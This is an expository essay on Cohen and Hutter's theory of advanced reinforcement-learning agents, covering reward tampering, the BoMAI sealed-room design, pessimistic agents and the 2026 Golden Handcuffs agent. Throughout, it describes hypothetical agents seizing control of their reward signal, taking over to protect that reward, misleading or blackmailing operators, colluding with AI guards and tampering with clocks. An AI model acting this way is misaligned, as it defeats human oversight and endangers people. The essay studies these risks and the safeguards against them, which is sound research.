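The argument starts from the assumption that the designers have a magic box, though no such box could exist. The box displays a number between 0 and 1 that shows how good the world is, as a fraction of how good it could be. This rules out the usual explanation for misbehaving agents, that somebody chose the reward carelessly. To get the number to the agent, the designers point a camera at the box. A program reads the digits in the image, and the agent receives the result as its reward.

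At least two world-models now fit everything the agent has seen. In the distal model, the reward equals the number on the box, while in the proximal model it equals the number the camera records. ("Distal" means far from the agent's computation, and "proximal" means near it.) Other proximal models place the source of reward even closer to the agent, for instance in the signal on a wire behind the camera.

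While nothing blocks the camera's view, each reward has the same probability under both models. More data of the same kind therefore won't shift weight from one model to the other, just as no observation could weaken the dogmatic prior while the agent followed its policy.

The agent could test the two models by putting a piece of paper with 0.9 written on it in front of the camera while the box shows 0.3. It would be certain to receive a reward of 0.9, because the designers connected it to the camera and not to the box. The distal model, which predicted 0.3, would lose its weight. In an article for The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter conclude that the agent would then try to maximise the number its camera records.

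The designers might try to prevent this by holding up the paper themselves during training and pressing a button that marks those rewards as void. Cohen replies that the proximal model then needs only a small amendment, that reward is what the camera sees unless someone is pressing the button. Each such trick makes the proximal model a little more complex without changing the distal model. Enough of them might make the proximal model too improbable for the agent to bother with, and Cohen would like researchers to investigate whether this could work.

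### When the experiment is worth its cost

An agent that plans rationally will run the experiment only if it expects to gain by it. Suppose honest work earns 0.8 per step under both models, and control of the camera would earn 1 per step if the proximal model is true. Suppose also that the experiment costs one whole step's reward. If the agent gives the proximal model a probability of $p$ and plans over $H$ steps, experimenting first is better than simply working when

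$$0.2\,p\,(H-1) > 0.8, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p\,(H-1) > 4$$

With $p = 0.01$, the experiment is worth running if the agent plans over more than 401 steps. An agent that plans over only five steps will never run it. With $p$ at one in a billion, the agent would have to plan over more than four billion steps. The example assumes that the agent could seize the camera and keep it, which the paper covers with separate assumptions.

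| Assumption about a sufficiently advanced agent | Where it may fail |
|---|---|
| 1. It forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as people do | Narrow tasks that a fixed routine can do well |
| 2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and takes the value of information into account | Agents built to plan in some other way |
| 3. Its prior does not favour the distal model overwhelmingly | Chess and other closed worlds |
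| 4. Experiments cost little compared with the reward at stake | Agents with short horizons |
| 5. Its actions allow some way of gaining lasting control over its reward, and it would find one | Agents whose actions cannot affect the outside world |
| 6. It can beat a less capable opponent in any contest that it is possible to win | Cohen sees little room for doubt |

The third assumption is the most open to doubt. Cohen himself thinks it fails for a chess program, because "I get reward when I win" is far simpler than a hypothesis about a planet where a computer simulates a chess game and someone could tamper with the result. But an agent that works with cameras, computers and people already has to model them, so the proximal model adds little complexity. Under Solomonoff's prior, a difference of 30 bits in program length would put $p$ near one in a billion. Nobody knows how large the difference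 is for a real task, though, and a trained network may not weight hypotheses by program length at all.

The fifth assumption is also hard to assess, because people can't safely test whether an agent could take over the world. The interviewers point out that large groups of people have tried to do so and failed, and Cohen agrees that it is hard. Whether the second assumption holds depends on the agent's design. Cohen says he has designed an agent that violates it, and *Pessimistic Bayesianism for conservative optimization and imitation* (Cohen, 2023) develops pessimism as a remedy for reward intervention.

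### From a camera to a catastrophe

Reward tampering is a threat to humanity when the agent plans over a long horizon. If the agent only covered its camera with a piece of paper or changed a value in its own memory, people would notice and switch it off, so it would earn very little reward in the long run. To collect the maximum reward for a million years, it would have to make sure that nobody could ever interfere.

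Even an agent in full control could still gain by lowering the probability of losing its reward, say from one in a million to one in ten million. Cohen and Hutter argue in The Decoder that more energy can always reduce the risk from asteroids, cosmic rays or meddling humans. People would therefore have to compete with the agent for all the usable energy on Earth, including the energy they need to grow food.

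Cohen doubts that the argument applies to agents that are only moderately advanced, since an agent too weak to take over would lose reward by trying. This makes the argument hard to test, because a weak agent's good behaviour is poor evidence of how a stronger agent with the same goal would behave.

Cohen also does not expect other AI systems to be reliable guards. If the guards are also reward maximisers, the stronger agent can offer to secure maximal reward for all of them, and they have no reason to refuse. The interviewers suggest giving one agent the goal of thwarting another. Cohen answers that this balance would be unstable because either agent might gain a small advantage, for example by winning the trust of the people they both talk to.

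### Reward as a signal

Another objection is that developers use reward to bring about some behaviour they have in mind, and "maximise total reward" is a convenient simplification of that aim. The simplification does no harm in a game if the agent is too weak to cheat, but AIXI and its relatives take it literally. They solve a problem in which reward never had to convey the designers' wishes, so it is unsurprising that no scheme of rewards conveys them. The magic box does not fix this, because however accurately it measures the state of the world, the agent disregards what the number was meant to convey.

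In practice, developers first train a model on a large amount of existing data and then reward it in fairly short episodes, through a channel that is fairly hard to tamper with. Short episodes make it easier to judge what deserves a reward, and the earlier training makes it easier to predict how the model will generalise. Future agents may well work over longer periods. But developers have a reason not to lengthen episodes past the point where they can still convey what they want through rewards, and a theory that leaves this out may describe agents nobody would build.

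Part of the objection is compatible with Cohen's argument. He agrees that a sufficiently short-sighted agent shouldn't intervene in its reward, because the fourth assumption fails. The fifth assumption would likewise fail if the agent couldn't reach the channel. On this reading, the objection is a prediction that developers will keep at least one assumption false because doing so suits them.

Cohen answers a related criticism with the example of an agent that has to play one unfamiliar video game after another. To do well, the agent must work out during each game what counts as success, so it has to treat some observation, such as the score on the screen, as evidence about its goal. That observation reaches it through hardware, and the agent may be able to interfere with the hardware whatever the developers meant the signal to convey. This argument is convincing for agents that keep learning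 their goals while they work. It is weaker for a system that learns its behavior in training and receives no reward afterwards, though Cohen expects such systems to be of limited use for some tasks.

Some theorists also expect long-horizon agents that never stop learning to become more like AIXI as their abilities grow, but they haven't yet shown this rigorously. Whether trained models pursue reward at all is a separate, partly empirical question. The main uncertainty about the objection is whether developers will keep episodes short when longer ones become more profitable.

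### The sealed room

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) proposes an agent called BoMAI ("Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence"), whose design includes short episodes and a protected channel. BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. Its actions are short texts on a screen. The operator reads them, types a reply and enters a reward between 0 and 1.

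The room has one door, and no information can leave while the door is closed. If the operator presses the button to open it, the episode ends before the door moves, and any remaining steps get a reward of 0. There is also a time limit. After the operator leaves, nothing more happens until someone comes in and starts a new episode. The door then locks again.

The agent maximises only the reward of the current episode. It can affect the outside world only through the operator, who can't act there until the episode is over. By then the operator has entered all the rewards, so power over the outside world wouldn't increase the agent's reward. Cohen and colleagues present this as an exception to the instrumental convergence thesis, the claim that an agent is likely to seek power because power helps with almost any goal.

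This design differs from older proposals to "box" an AI because it puts the operator in the room. If the operator sits outside, the agent can talk to someone who is free to act in the world while the agent is still collecting reward. Cohen finds it convincing that an advanced agent could exploit this arrangement.

An appendix to the 2019 paper sketches how to build the room. The operator sits in a glass box, surrounded in turn by a near-vacuum, a concrete shell, a second near-vacuum and another concrete shell with a cage that blocks radio waves. The operator types by interrupting laser beams. If the pressure rises in either vacuum, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the whole installation with the operator inside. Cohen and colleagues consider the risk to the operator much smaller than a coal miner's, and the cost within reach of a state or a large company. They also consider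 whether someone outside could track the operator's movements from the neutrinos a human body blocks, but dismiss this because a body stops only about one every few years.

### How the boxed agent learns

BoMAI is Bayesian, but it plans with a single world-model instead of the whole mixture. At the start of each episode, it picks the model with the highest posterior probability and follows the policy that would earn the most reward in that model before the episode ends. The agent pursues reward only within the current episode, but it learns from all earlier ones.

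Like Mentee, BoMAI explores only by deferring to a human mentor, who is a different person from the operator. Because BoMAI acts in episodes, its rule for deferring can be simpler than Mentee's. It defers for a whole episode with a probability proportional to the information it expects to gain, capped at 1.

Under the same assumptions about hypotheses and priors, BoMAI has Mentee's two guarantees, with reward counted per episode. The proof also limits how much the agent defers in total. If $p_i$ is the probability of deferring in episode $i$, then

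$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_i p_i^2\right] \leq \frac{\eta \, \mathrm{Ent}(w)}{w(\pi^m)\, w(\mu)}$$

where $\eta$ sets how readily the agent defers, $\mathrm{Ent}(w)$ is the entropy of the prior, and $w(\pi^m)$ and $w(\mu)$ are the prior weights of the mentor's policy and the true world. With $\eta = 1$, an entropy of 10 and a weight of one in a thousand for each, the bound is ten million, which would allow the mentor to run ten million entire episodes. So the proof shows that the agent's need for the mentor fades, but not that it fades within anybody's working life.

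### A prior that penalises memory

The room alone doesn't remove the motive, because the agent acts on its world-model, which may be wrong. Cohen and colleagues give an example that closely resembles the camera and the box. The computer stores each reward in a memory cell. In one world-model, the reward is the number the operator enters. In another, it is whatever the cell finally contains, even if someone changes it after the episode. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both models fit all the data. An agent that plans with the second might try to trick the operator into starting a process outside the room that would later write a higher number to the cell.

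Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter therefore choose a prior that makes the second kind of model improbable. Each world-model is a Turing machine, a simple formal computer that reads and writes symbols on tapes. It alternates between two phases:

- During an episode, the machine reads the agent's actions and writes out observations and rewards. For this it has a working tape of only $\ell$ cells.
- Between episodes, it can use an unlimited tape, but it can't write out any observations or rewards.

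The prior weight of a model shrinks with the number of cells it needs during an episode:

$$w(\nu) \propto \beta^{\ell}, \qquad 0 < \beta < 1$$

With $\beta = 0.01$, each extra cell divides the weight by a hundred. An accurate model of the sealed room can treat the outside world as frozen during the episode and, after the episode ends, compute what happened there on the unlimited tape. A model in which reward depends on the outside consequences of the agent's actions must compute those consequences before it outputs the reward, so it needs space for them on the short tape. The penalty applies to memory rather than program length because the dangerous model's program may be just as short as the harmless one's.

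### The theorem and its assumption

A world-model is "benign" if its rewards match some feature of the real world that does not depend on outside events caused by the agent's actions in the same episode. The number that the operator enters is such a feature. The later content of the memory cell is not, because an outside accomplice could change it. If $\hat{\nu}^{(i)}$ is the model that the agent uses in episode $i$, the safety theorem is

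$$\lim_{\beta \to 0} P\left[\hat{\nu}^{(i)} \text{ is benign in every episode after some point}\right] = 1$$

With a severe enough penalty on memory, the agent almost certainly ends up planning only with benign models, so it expects no benefit from power outside the room.

The theorem relies on the Space Requirements Assumption, under which any model that predicts the agent's future almost perfectly but is not benign needs more memory during an episode than the true model $\mu$. By an earlier theorem of Hutter's, the agent's chosen model eventually predicts almost perfectly. If $\beta$ is small enough, the agent also probably stops choosing models that need more memory than $\mu$. So if the agent kept returning to models that are not benign, those models would eventually have to be accurate while needing no more memory than $\mu$, which contradicts the assumption.

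The required $\beta$ may be very small. Cohen and colleagues leave open how the prior depends on the program. If the prior is the program's weight times $\beta^\ell$, their proof gives an upper bound of roughly $\beta$ divided by the true program's weight on the chance that oversized models keep coming back. For a bound of 1% and a true program with a weight of one in a thousand, $\beta$ has to be about 0.00001. A program for the real world would have a far smaller weight, and nobody knows what it is, so the designers couldn't calculate a safe value of $\beta$. A smaller $\beta$ also delays learning, because it penalizes larger models more harshly. At $\beta = 0.00001$, if a correct model needs ten more cells than a wrong one, the penalty lowers its prior relative to the wrong model's by a factor of $10^{50}$, and the agent needs about 166 bits of evidence to make up the difference.

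The assumption rests on the idea that modeling a room and part of the world outside takes more memory than modeling the room alone. This is plausible, and it only has to hold for models that stay close to the truth over the agent's entire future, which excludes any model that saves memory by making small but persistent mistakes. The assumption would fail if a compact description of the outside world could generate the events in the room with less memory than a direct description of the room. Cohen and colleagues don't prove that this can't happen.

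The paper offers some preliminary evidence from a public leaderboard for OpenAI Gym, a collection of simulated test environments. For each environment, it selects the agent with the smallest network among those that used a neural network and scored above the median. It measures memory by the width of the network's widest layer, and the size of the environment by how many numbers describe its state. Across ten environments, the networks tended to be wider for larger environments. The width was 20 for an environment described by two numbers, and 400 and 1,600 for two environments described by 24 numbers.

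This is weak support. The last two environments have states of the same size, yet one network is four times as wide as the other, so something besides size matters a great deal. Several of the agents use methods such as deep Q-learning, which estimates the value of actions without building a world-model. The assumption is also about a small system and a larger one that contains it, whereas the leaderboard covers unrelated tasks. Cohen and colleagues propose comparing nested systems next, and claim only to have shown that evidence can bear on the question.

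### Before the limit, and inside the room

The theorem doesn't cover the period before the agent settles on benign models. For that period, Cohen and colleagues offer an informal argument that they admit is "hand-waving". They argue that the agent would learn very early that opening the door ends its reward, especially if the mentor demonstrates this on purpose, but would need much longer to form an accurate picture of an outside world it never observes directly. So an agent with a dangerous plan would already know that the plan is useless.

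The proof also assumes that nobody has tampered with the computer. In the interview, Cohen considers a short-sighted agent with a one-hour limit that might find a way to break the clock. A safe episode length would then depend on how long the agent needs to break the clock, which may be much less time than it needs to take over the world.

Inside the room, the agent still has a motive to mislead the operator, because a convincing answer gets the same reward as a correct one. Cohen and colleagues think people can correct this by trial and error, since the mistakes aren't fatal. If a proposal turns out to be flawed, better-informed operators can go back in and ask for the best argument against the next one. They worry more that the agent might blackmail the operator by threatening to cause damage outside unless it gets a high reward. But the agent could carry out the threat only through the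 operator, who can defeat it by doing nothing after leaving the room. This defence depends on the operator recognising the threat and staying calm. It doesn't protect against advice that the operator sincerely believes and that does harm once people follow it.

The design also limits what the agent can do. The agent can't run a laboratory or manage a power grid, because its work can only be used through what the operator learns from it. For a project that takes years, such as developing a new cancer treatment, the operator has to decide on the reward before leaving the room, long before anyone can know whether the treatment works.

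## The pessimistic agent of 2020

Cohen and Hutter's 2020 agent acts in the open world, not in a sealed room like BoMAI's. It plans for the worst of the world-models it still finds plausible, and it learns from a mentor which behaviour is normal. Its designers don't have to list every outcome it should avoid, a task Cohen and Hutter consider infeasible in a complex environment.

### Planning for the worst plausible world

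At each step, the agent ranks its world-models by posterior weight. It takes them from the top until their combined weight exceeds a threshold $\beta$ between 0 and 1, and ignores the rest. If $\mathcal{M}_t^\beta$ is the resulting set, the agent's own plan is the policy

$$\pi^\beta = \arg\max_\pi \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}_t^\beta} V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t})$$

The minimum is the policy's pessimistic value, its expected reward under the worst model in the set. Cohen and Hutter call an agent with $\beta = 0.95$ "95% pessimistic".

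Suppose a familiar action is worth 0.8 under every model. A new action is worth 1 under a model with probability 0.97 and 0 under a model with probability 0.03.

| Agent | Models it uses | Familiar action | New action | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bayesian | Both, averaged | 0.8 | 0.97 | New |
| Pessimist, β = 0.95 | The more probable one | 0.8 | 1 | New |
| Pessimist, β = 0.98 | Both, at their worst | 0.8 | 0 | Familiar |

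The more probable model alone exceeds the threshold of 0.95, so the less pessimistic agent considers only that model. At a threshold of 0.98, the set must include both models, and the new action's pessimistic value drops to 0.

A mildly pessimistic agent can take more risk than a Bayesian agent. If the familiar action were worth 0.98, the Bayesian would keep to it, while the 95% pessimist would still switch to the new one. This is because the Bayesian counts an unlikely danger in proportion to its probability, but the pessimist either considers it in full or ignores it. A model is guaranteed to be in the pessimist's set only if its weight is above $1-\beta$, so $\beta$ has to be high enough that every model predicting a danger that matters has a weight above $1-\beta$.

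Worst-case planning is older than this agent. In 1994, Matthias Heger proposed a learner that maximises its worst possible return. Chris Gaskett found in 2003 that such extreme pessimism did more harm than good in practice. Garud Iyengar and others later planned for the worst case within some margin of error around the estimated probabilities of moving from one state to another. Cohen and Hutter object that these methods need good estimates for every state, including the failure states, so the agent would have to visit the states it should avoid. Their agent is the reverse of a 2015 design by Peter Sunehag and Hutter, which plans for the best case in a set of models to encourage exploration.

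### Deferring when the mentor might do better

Without help, the 98% pessimist would avoid the new action forever, because nothing it does would change the weights of 0.97 and 0.03. Like Mentee, it therefore leaves exploration to a mentor and keeps a posterior over the mentor's possible policies. Unlike Mentee, it decides when to defer by comparing rewards, not by how much it expects to learn. At each step, it goes through the following procedure:

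1. It draws a world-model and a mentor policy at random from its posteriors, and calculates the value $X$ of that policy in that model.
2. It calculates $Y$, the highest pessimistic value of any policy.
3. It draws a positive random number $Z$, for example uniformly between 0 and 2.
4. It defers if $X > Y + Z$, or if $Y = 0$. Otherwise it follows its own plan.

Suppose the 98% pessimist is sure that the mentor would take the new action. Its own best option gives $Y = 0.8$. With probability 0.97 it draws the favourable model, which gives $X = 1$. It then defers to the mentor if $Z$ is below 0.2, which happens one time in ten, so it defers on just under 10% of steps. Once the mentor has taken the new action and received a reward, the model that predicted 0 loses all its weight. $Y$ rises to 1, so $X$ can no longer exceed it, and the agent takes the new action on its own from then on.

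Cohen and Hutter call $Y = 0$ the zero condition. It means that every policy earns nothing in some plausible model, and the agent is then certain to defer. To keep the agent from deferring forever, the operators must always give it at least some small positive reward, though it continues to consider a reward of 0 possible. If the operators broke this rule, the agent's performance guarantees might fail, but its safety guarantee would still hold.

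Like Mentee, the agent does at least as well as its mentor in the long run, and its probability of deferring goes to zero. Both results hold with probability 1 if the true world and the mentor's policy are among the agent's hypotheses.

The proof first shows that the predictions of all the models in $\mathcal{M}_t^\beta$ about the results of the agent's own behaviour eventually match the true world. If the mentor's policy kept looking better than the agent's by some fixed margin, the agent would keep deferring with at least some minimum probability. By watching the mentor, it would learn to predict the next step under the mentor's policy, then the next two steps, and so on. Any remaining advantage would have to come from rewards further and further in the future. But discounting eventually shrinks such rewards below any fixed margin, which contradicts the assumption that the mentor's advantage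 persists.

Neither result gives a rate. The probability of deferring to the mentor can fall to zero even if the agent never stops deferring. For example, if the agent deferred with probability $1/t$ at step $t$, it would defer about 14 times on average in the first million steps and would keep deferring occasionally forever.

The first result also has the same gap as Mentee's theorem, because an agent in a trap still satisfies it. Plaut and colleagues therefore class it with the guarantees that hold regardless of earlier errors. Cohen and Hutter rely on a separate safety theorem to keep the agent out of traps.

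### The Probably Respecting Precedent theorem

For this theorem, an event $E$ is a set of histories that end with an action. The event happens when the agent's history, including the latest action, belongs to the set. "The agent has pressed the red button" is an event, and so is "everyone is probably about to be dead", an example from Cohen's post announcing the agent. According to the theorem, if the agent is sufficiently pessimistic, $E$ will probably either never happen or first happen on a step when the mentor chose the action.

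The designers need only an upper limit on the computation required to recognise $E$, not a definition of it. They need the limit because the agent's class of world-models has to contain every model up to a matching limit. For example, if the class contains all models that run in polynomial time, $E$ can be any event that a program can recognise in polynomial time.

The proof uses a world-model $\mu_E$ that copies the true world $\mu$ until $E$ happens and then gives a reward of 0 forever. A computer can run this model by running $\mu$ and checking at each step whether $E$ has happened, so $\mu_E$ is in the class and has some prior weight. Let $c_E = w(\mu_E)/w(\mu)$ be the ratio of its prior weight to that of $\mu$. Until $E$ happens, the two models make identical predictions, so no observation can change this ratio, just as none could shift weight away from the dogmatic prior's threats.

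The weight of $\mu$ can fall by chance, but it seldom falls far. Its reciprocal behaves like a gambler's fortune in a fair game, whose expected value never changes. The probability that such a fortune ever reaches 100 times its starting size is at most 1%. So with probability at least 99%, the weight of $\mu$ never falls to a hundredth of its starting value, and the weight of $\mu_E$ always stays above $c_E\, w(\mu)/100$.

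If $1-\beta$ is no larger than that, $\mu_E$ is always in the agent's set of plausible models until $E$ happens. Any policy that would cause $E$ now has a pessimistic value of 0. If some other policy has a positive pessimistic value, the agent prefers it. If none does, the zero condition holds and the mentor chooses. Either way, the agent doesn't cause $E$. For a general $\beta$, the same argument gives

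$$P\left[\text{the agent never causes } E \text{ for the first time}\right] \geq 1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\, w(\mu)}$$

The proof gives a slightly stronger result than the theorem. The guarantee can fail only if the agent's weight on the true environment falls too low, and this failure is the same for every event. A single value of $\beta$ therefore protects at once against all events with a $c_E$ above some level, so there is no need to add up a separate risk for each one.

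But the theorem offers less protection when a disaster happens long after the action that caused it. Suppose the agent lights a fuse at step 100 and the explosion comes at step 150. By then, nobody can prevent the explosion, so every policy has a pessimistic value of 0 and the agent defers to the mentor. The explosion takes place on the mentor's turn, so the theorem holds even though the agent lit the fuse. Cohen's remedy is to apply the theorem to the event "the agent takes an action that will probably lead to an explosion", which happens at step 100. This event may be much harder to recognise, though, since a program would have to predict the consequences of the action. The remedy may therefore require a higher $\beta$ or a larger class of world-models.

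The theorem also protects only against an event's first occurrence. Once the mentor has pressed the red button and received a normal reward, $\mu_E$ is refuted and the agent may press the button too. If the mentor had pressed it only on a Monday, "the button is pressed on a Sunday" would still be unprecedented, but recognising that event takes a longer program, so the theorem gives less protection against it.

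### How much pessimism the theorem needs

The required $\beta$ is extreme even for tiny worlds. Under a prior that halves the weight for each extra bit of program, let the event take 20 bits to describe and the true world 30, so that $c_E = 2^{-20}$ and $w(\mu) = 2^{-30}$. For a 99% guarantee,

$$1 - \beta \leq 0.01 \times 2^{-50} \approx 9 \times 10^{-18}$$

This $\beta$ begins with seventeen nines after the decimal point, and ordinary 64-bit arithmetic would round it to exactly 1. Each extra bit in the description of the event or the world halves the largest allowed value of $1-\beta$. With a world-model of 1,000 bits, about as long as one line of text, $1-\beta$ would have to be about $10^{-309}$.

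Cohen and Hutter reply that $w(\mu)$ is less of an obstacle than it appears. The mentor could choose the first $N$ actions, and the agent could then use its posterior as its new prior. If this raised the weight of the truth to 0.5, the 20-bit event would need $1-\beta$ of only about $5 \times 10^{-9}$.

The reply helps with only one of the two factors. The mentor's actions don't change $c_E$ as long as the mentor avoids $E$, so the difficulty with complicated events remains. The weight of the truth can also rise only so far. Models that agree with the truth about everything the mentor does, but not about what would happen otherwise, keep the same weight relative to it however long the mentor acts. The truth can reach a weight of 0.5 only if it started with at least as much weight as all those models together. Nobody knows whether a true model of the real world would start with that much.

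*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) proves a negative theorem that points to the same weakness. In a setting with no prior over worlds, any algorithm whose questions become rare is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor could have avoided it with certainty. Cohen and Hutter's result is compatible with this because it depends on the prior weight $w(\mu)$ of the true world. For any fixed $\beta$, some worlds have so little weight that the bound guarantees nothing. Ebtekar and Cohen's simpler successor (2026) removes $w(\mu)$ from the safety bound.

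No one can run the agent as defined. An appendix to the 2020 paper gives an algorithm that comes within a chosen margin of the best pessimistic value by evaluating every possible future up to some horizon. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a margin of 0.01, the horizon is 459 steps. Even with only two actions, two observations and two rewards, the algorithm would have to evaluate more than $10^{414}$ futures at every step.

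Cohen suggests replacing the search for the worst model with an adversary, a second program that looks for a simple world-model that fits the past but makes the agent's plan look bad. This would take much less computation. But the theorem requires $\mu_E$ to be in the set at every step, and an adversary that failed to find it even once might let the agent cause the disaster. Cohen acknowledges that practical approximations may lose the safety results.

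### Why unprecedented change is useless to the agent

Cohen and Hutter call an event "possibly instrumentally useful" if there is some future in which the agent causes it and can still expect a positive value. The proof also shows that, with the same probability as in the safety theorem, no unprecedented event in the class is useful in this sense by the agent's pessimistic estimate, because $\mu_E$ predicts no reward from the event onwards. For example, if no mentor has ever seized a power grid, the agent would expect to gain nothing by seizing one.

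Unlike BoMAI, the pessimistic agent may plan over any horizon, but it can't rule out that gaining power would end all its reward, which deters it from seeking power. This deterrent doesn't apply to forms of power with a precedent. If the mentor has earned money or persuaded people, the agent may do the same, perhaps on a much larger scale, unless reaching that scale is itself a simple enough event for the deterrent to apply.

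Pessimism might also stop the agent from tampering with its reward. In an example from Cohen and Hutter, the agent has one model in which reward follows the operators' satisfaction and another in which it follows the keys pressed on a computer, as with the box and the camera earlier. Suppose honest work is worth 0.8 under both models. Seizing the keyboard is worth 1 under the keyboard model and 0 under the satisfaction model, which has a probability of 0.001. An ordinary Bayesian would seize the keyboard, because its expected value is 0.999. A pessimist with $\beta = 0.9995$ has to include both models, so it gives seizing the keyboard a value of 0 and honest work a value of 0.8, and it keeps working.

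Here the agent needs far less pessimism than the safety theorem requires, provided the satisfaction model isn't too improbable. Cohen and Hutter present this argument as a motivation for pessimism, not as a proof. It assumes that the agent has a model of its operators' satisfaction and doesn't get evidence against that model in some other way, for instance from an operator who accidentally presses the wrong key. A single such accident could refute the simplest version of the model and leave only versions that allow for errors.

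### A mentor who flips coins

An action that the mentor would never take is one example of an unprecedented event. The mentor won't cause this event, and a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably won't be the first to cause it. The agent therefore probably takes only actions that the mentor might take, if a program can recognise these actions quickly enough. This result rules out little if the mentor is a human who might press any key by mistake, because the mentor then has a positive probability of taking every action.

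Cohen and Hutter wondered whether the agent would become indistinguishable from its mentor as $\beta$ approached 1. They found a counterexample in which the agent has two actions, heads and tails. Heads gives a reward of 1 and tails gives 1/2. The mentor chooses by flipping a fair coin, so its policy has a value of 0.75. With probability 1, the agent's long-run share of heads stays above one half by some margin, however high $\beta$ is.

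This is because the agent has to match the mentor's value in the long run. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and the agent has just chosen tails. If heads never made up more than half of its choices from that point on, the agent could do no better than alternate, starting with tails. That has a value of about 0.737, less than the mentor's 0.75, because the lower reward comes first in each pair. So heads must soon outnumber tails, and the same holds after every later choice of tails.

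Suppose an observer suspects that the coin favours heads and keeps a tally. If only the mentor chose, the observer would have a small chance of ever becoming 99% certain of a bias, but with the agent involved, the observer is sure to become so if the suspected bias is small enough. Reaching this certainty is an unprecedented event, so the safety theorem applies to it. At a high enough $\beta$, the mentor therefore probably makes the final flip that convinces the observer. As with the fuse, the theorem does not prevent the agent's earlier choices from bringing the tally close to that point.

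The example also shows that the agent can do better than its mentor. Cohen and Hutter regard this as its main advantage over an imitator, including the pessimistic imitation learner that Cohen developed later. To judge how much better than a human a 99% pessimist might do, they ask how often people overlook patterns that their own observations make 99% certain, and they tentatively answer "very often".

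At the $\beta$ required for safety, the agent would have to be certain of a pattern to seventeen decimal places to rely on it. It can become that certain about something it sees every day. Starting from even odds, 57 observations would be enough if each is twice as likely under the pattern as without it. But no number of ordinary observations can make the agent that certain about what follows an action nobody has ever tried.

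### Harmless novelty

The model $\mu_E$ predicts ruin after any unprecedented event, good or bad. An agent pessimistic enough to avoid releasing a new poison will also avoid releasing a new medicine if the two take about as many bits to describe. *“How conservative” should the partial maximisers be?* (2020) raises this problem with the example of an unexpected red button connected to nuclear weapons. Whether the agent should press it depends on whether it starts or cancels a launch. The essay adds that there is no principled way to set $\beta$, and that the best value may differ between worlds that are all still possible.

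Another reader of Cohen and Hutter's announcement complained that such an agent would not take extreme action even in extreme circumstances. The mentor is a partial answer. If an alarm goes off for the first time, that event has already happened whichever action the agent chooses. So if the event is simple enough, every policy has a pessimistic value of 0, and the mentor takes over and can do something drastic. If the alarm was harmless, the next positive reward refutes the model that predicted ruin, and the agent resumes acting. A slightly more complicated model that predicts ruin a step later may make the agent defer to the mentor again, but this can't go on forever.

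In the same way, the agent can learn that an action is harmless, provided that the mentor is willing to try it. But the mentor may be unable to distinguish a button that launches missiles from one that cancels a launch. The pessimistic agent then passes the decision to a human without making it any easier. If an action requires abilities that no human has, no human mentor can set a precedent for it.

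Sufficiently complex events can get around this restriction, whether they are useful or dangerous. If an event's description is long enough, $c_E$ is so small that $\mu_E$ may drop out of the agent's set, and the agent may then cause the event without asking its mentor. The agent can surpass its mentor through complex plans of this kind, or by recombining familiar actions as in the coin-flip example. A higher $\beta$ blocks this route for more disasters, but also for more discoveries. Cohen and Hutter's agent separates new events by how hard they are to describe, which is not reliably related to how much harm they do.

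Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, commented on the post that announced Cohen and Hutter's agent. He doubts that any method that ignores human values can be both safe enough to rule out every catastrophe and useful enough to replace other AI techniques. He still thinks the approach has merit, because an AI that never did anything drastic in unfamiliar situations would avoid the worst outcomes. Cohen concedes in the post that a more pessimistic agent would need more observations before it started to act for itself, and that one pessimistic enough to be safe might never become much better than a human.

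## The Golden Handcuffs agent of 2026

The safety theorem for the pessimistic agent of 2020 requires extreme pessimism even in a tiny world. In April 2026, Ebtekar and Cohen published a simpler design. Their agent averages over its world-models like any other Bayesian agent and is unusual only in the range of rewards it considers possible. The rewards it receives always lie between 0 and 1, but its prior includes world-models with rewards as low as $-L$, where $L$ is a large number that the designers choose.

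"Golden handcuffs" is a business term for pay so generous that an employee can't afford to leave. An agent that has earned high rewards for some time is in a similar position. Suppose $L$ is 99 and familiar work earns 0.8 per step. A new scheme can raise this to at most 1, a gain of 0.2, but if it leads to a reward of −99 forever, the agent loses 99.8. If the probability of ruin is $p$, the scheme is worth at most $1 - 100p$, which is less than 0.8 once $p$ exceeds 0.002. In general, an agent that earns $v$ per step keeps to its familiar work whenever

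$$p > \frac{1-v}{L+1}$$

When $v = 0.99$, a probability of ruin just above 0.0001 is enough to deter the agent, but when $v = 0.1$, the probability must exceed 0.009. Designers who want a cautious agent therefore have a reason to give it high rewards.

Long experience doesn't remove this caution. Millions of ordinary rewards refute the world-models in which −99 occurs at random, but not those that match all experience so far and predict −99 forever after some particular new event. So the agent stays wary of anything it hasn't often done, even as it relaxes about familiar actions. Reading its own design documents wouldn't reassure it either, because the safety theorem below holds for every possible history, including one in which the agent reads that the penalty never comes.

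### The trigger and the rollouts

The agent takes the Bayes-optimal action at each step, with two exceptions. One is a safety trigger, which has a mentor choose the action if $V^*_\xi(h_{<t})$, the highest value that any policy has under the agent's mixture, is −1 or lower. True rewards are never negative, so a policy's true value can't fall below 0, and an estimate that low can only come from dangers that the agent hasn't ruled out.

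Suppose that, whatever the agent does next, it assigns a probability of $p$ to a reward of $-L$ from now on. Even if every other possibility brought the maximum reward, the value would be at most

$$V \leq (1-p) \cdot 1 + p \cdot (-L) = 1 - (L+1)\,p$$

With $L = 99$, this is $1 - 100p$, so the trigger must fire once $p$ reaches 0.02. It may fire sooner, at a probability of about 0.018, if the agent expects 0.8 rather than 1 when all goes well. The trigger is for situations in which every option looks dangerous. If only one action does, the agent chooses another and stays in control.

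The other exception teaches the agent what its mentors can do. At random moments, the agent draws one of its mentors and lets that mentor act for a fixed number of steps, which Ebtekar and Cohen call a rollout. At step $t$, a rollout starts with probability $\eta(t)$ and lasts $H(t)$ steps:

$$\eta(t) = t^{-1/3}, \qquad H(t) = \frac{\ln t}{6(1-\gamma)}$$

Rollouts thus become rarer and longer. For a discount factor of 0.99, the schedule works out as follows.

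| Around step | Chance that a rollout starts | Length in steps | Share of steps in rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 115 | 93% |
| 1 million | 1% | 230 | 70% |
| 1 billion | 0.1% | 345 | 26% |
| 1 trillion | 0.01% | 461 | 4% |

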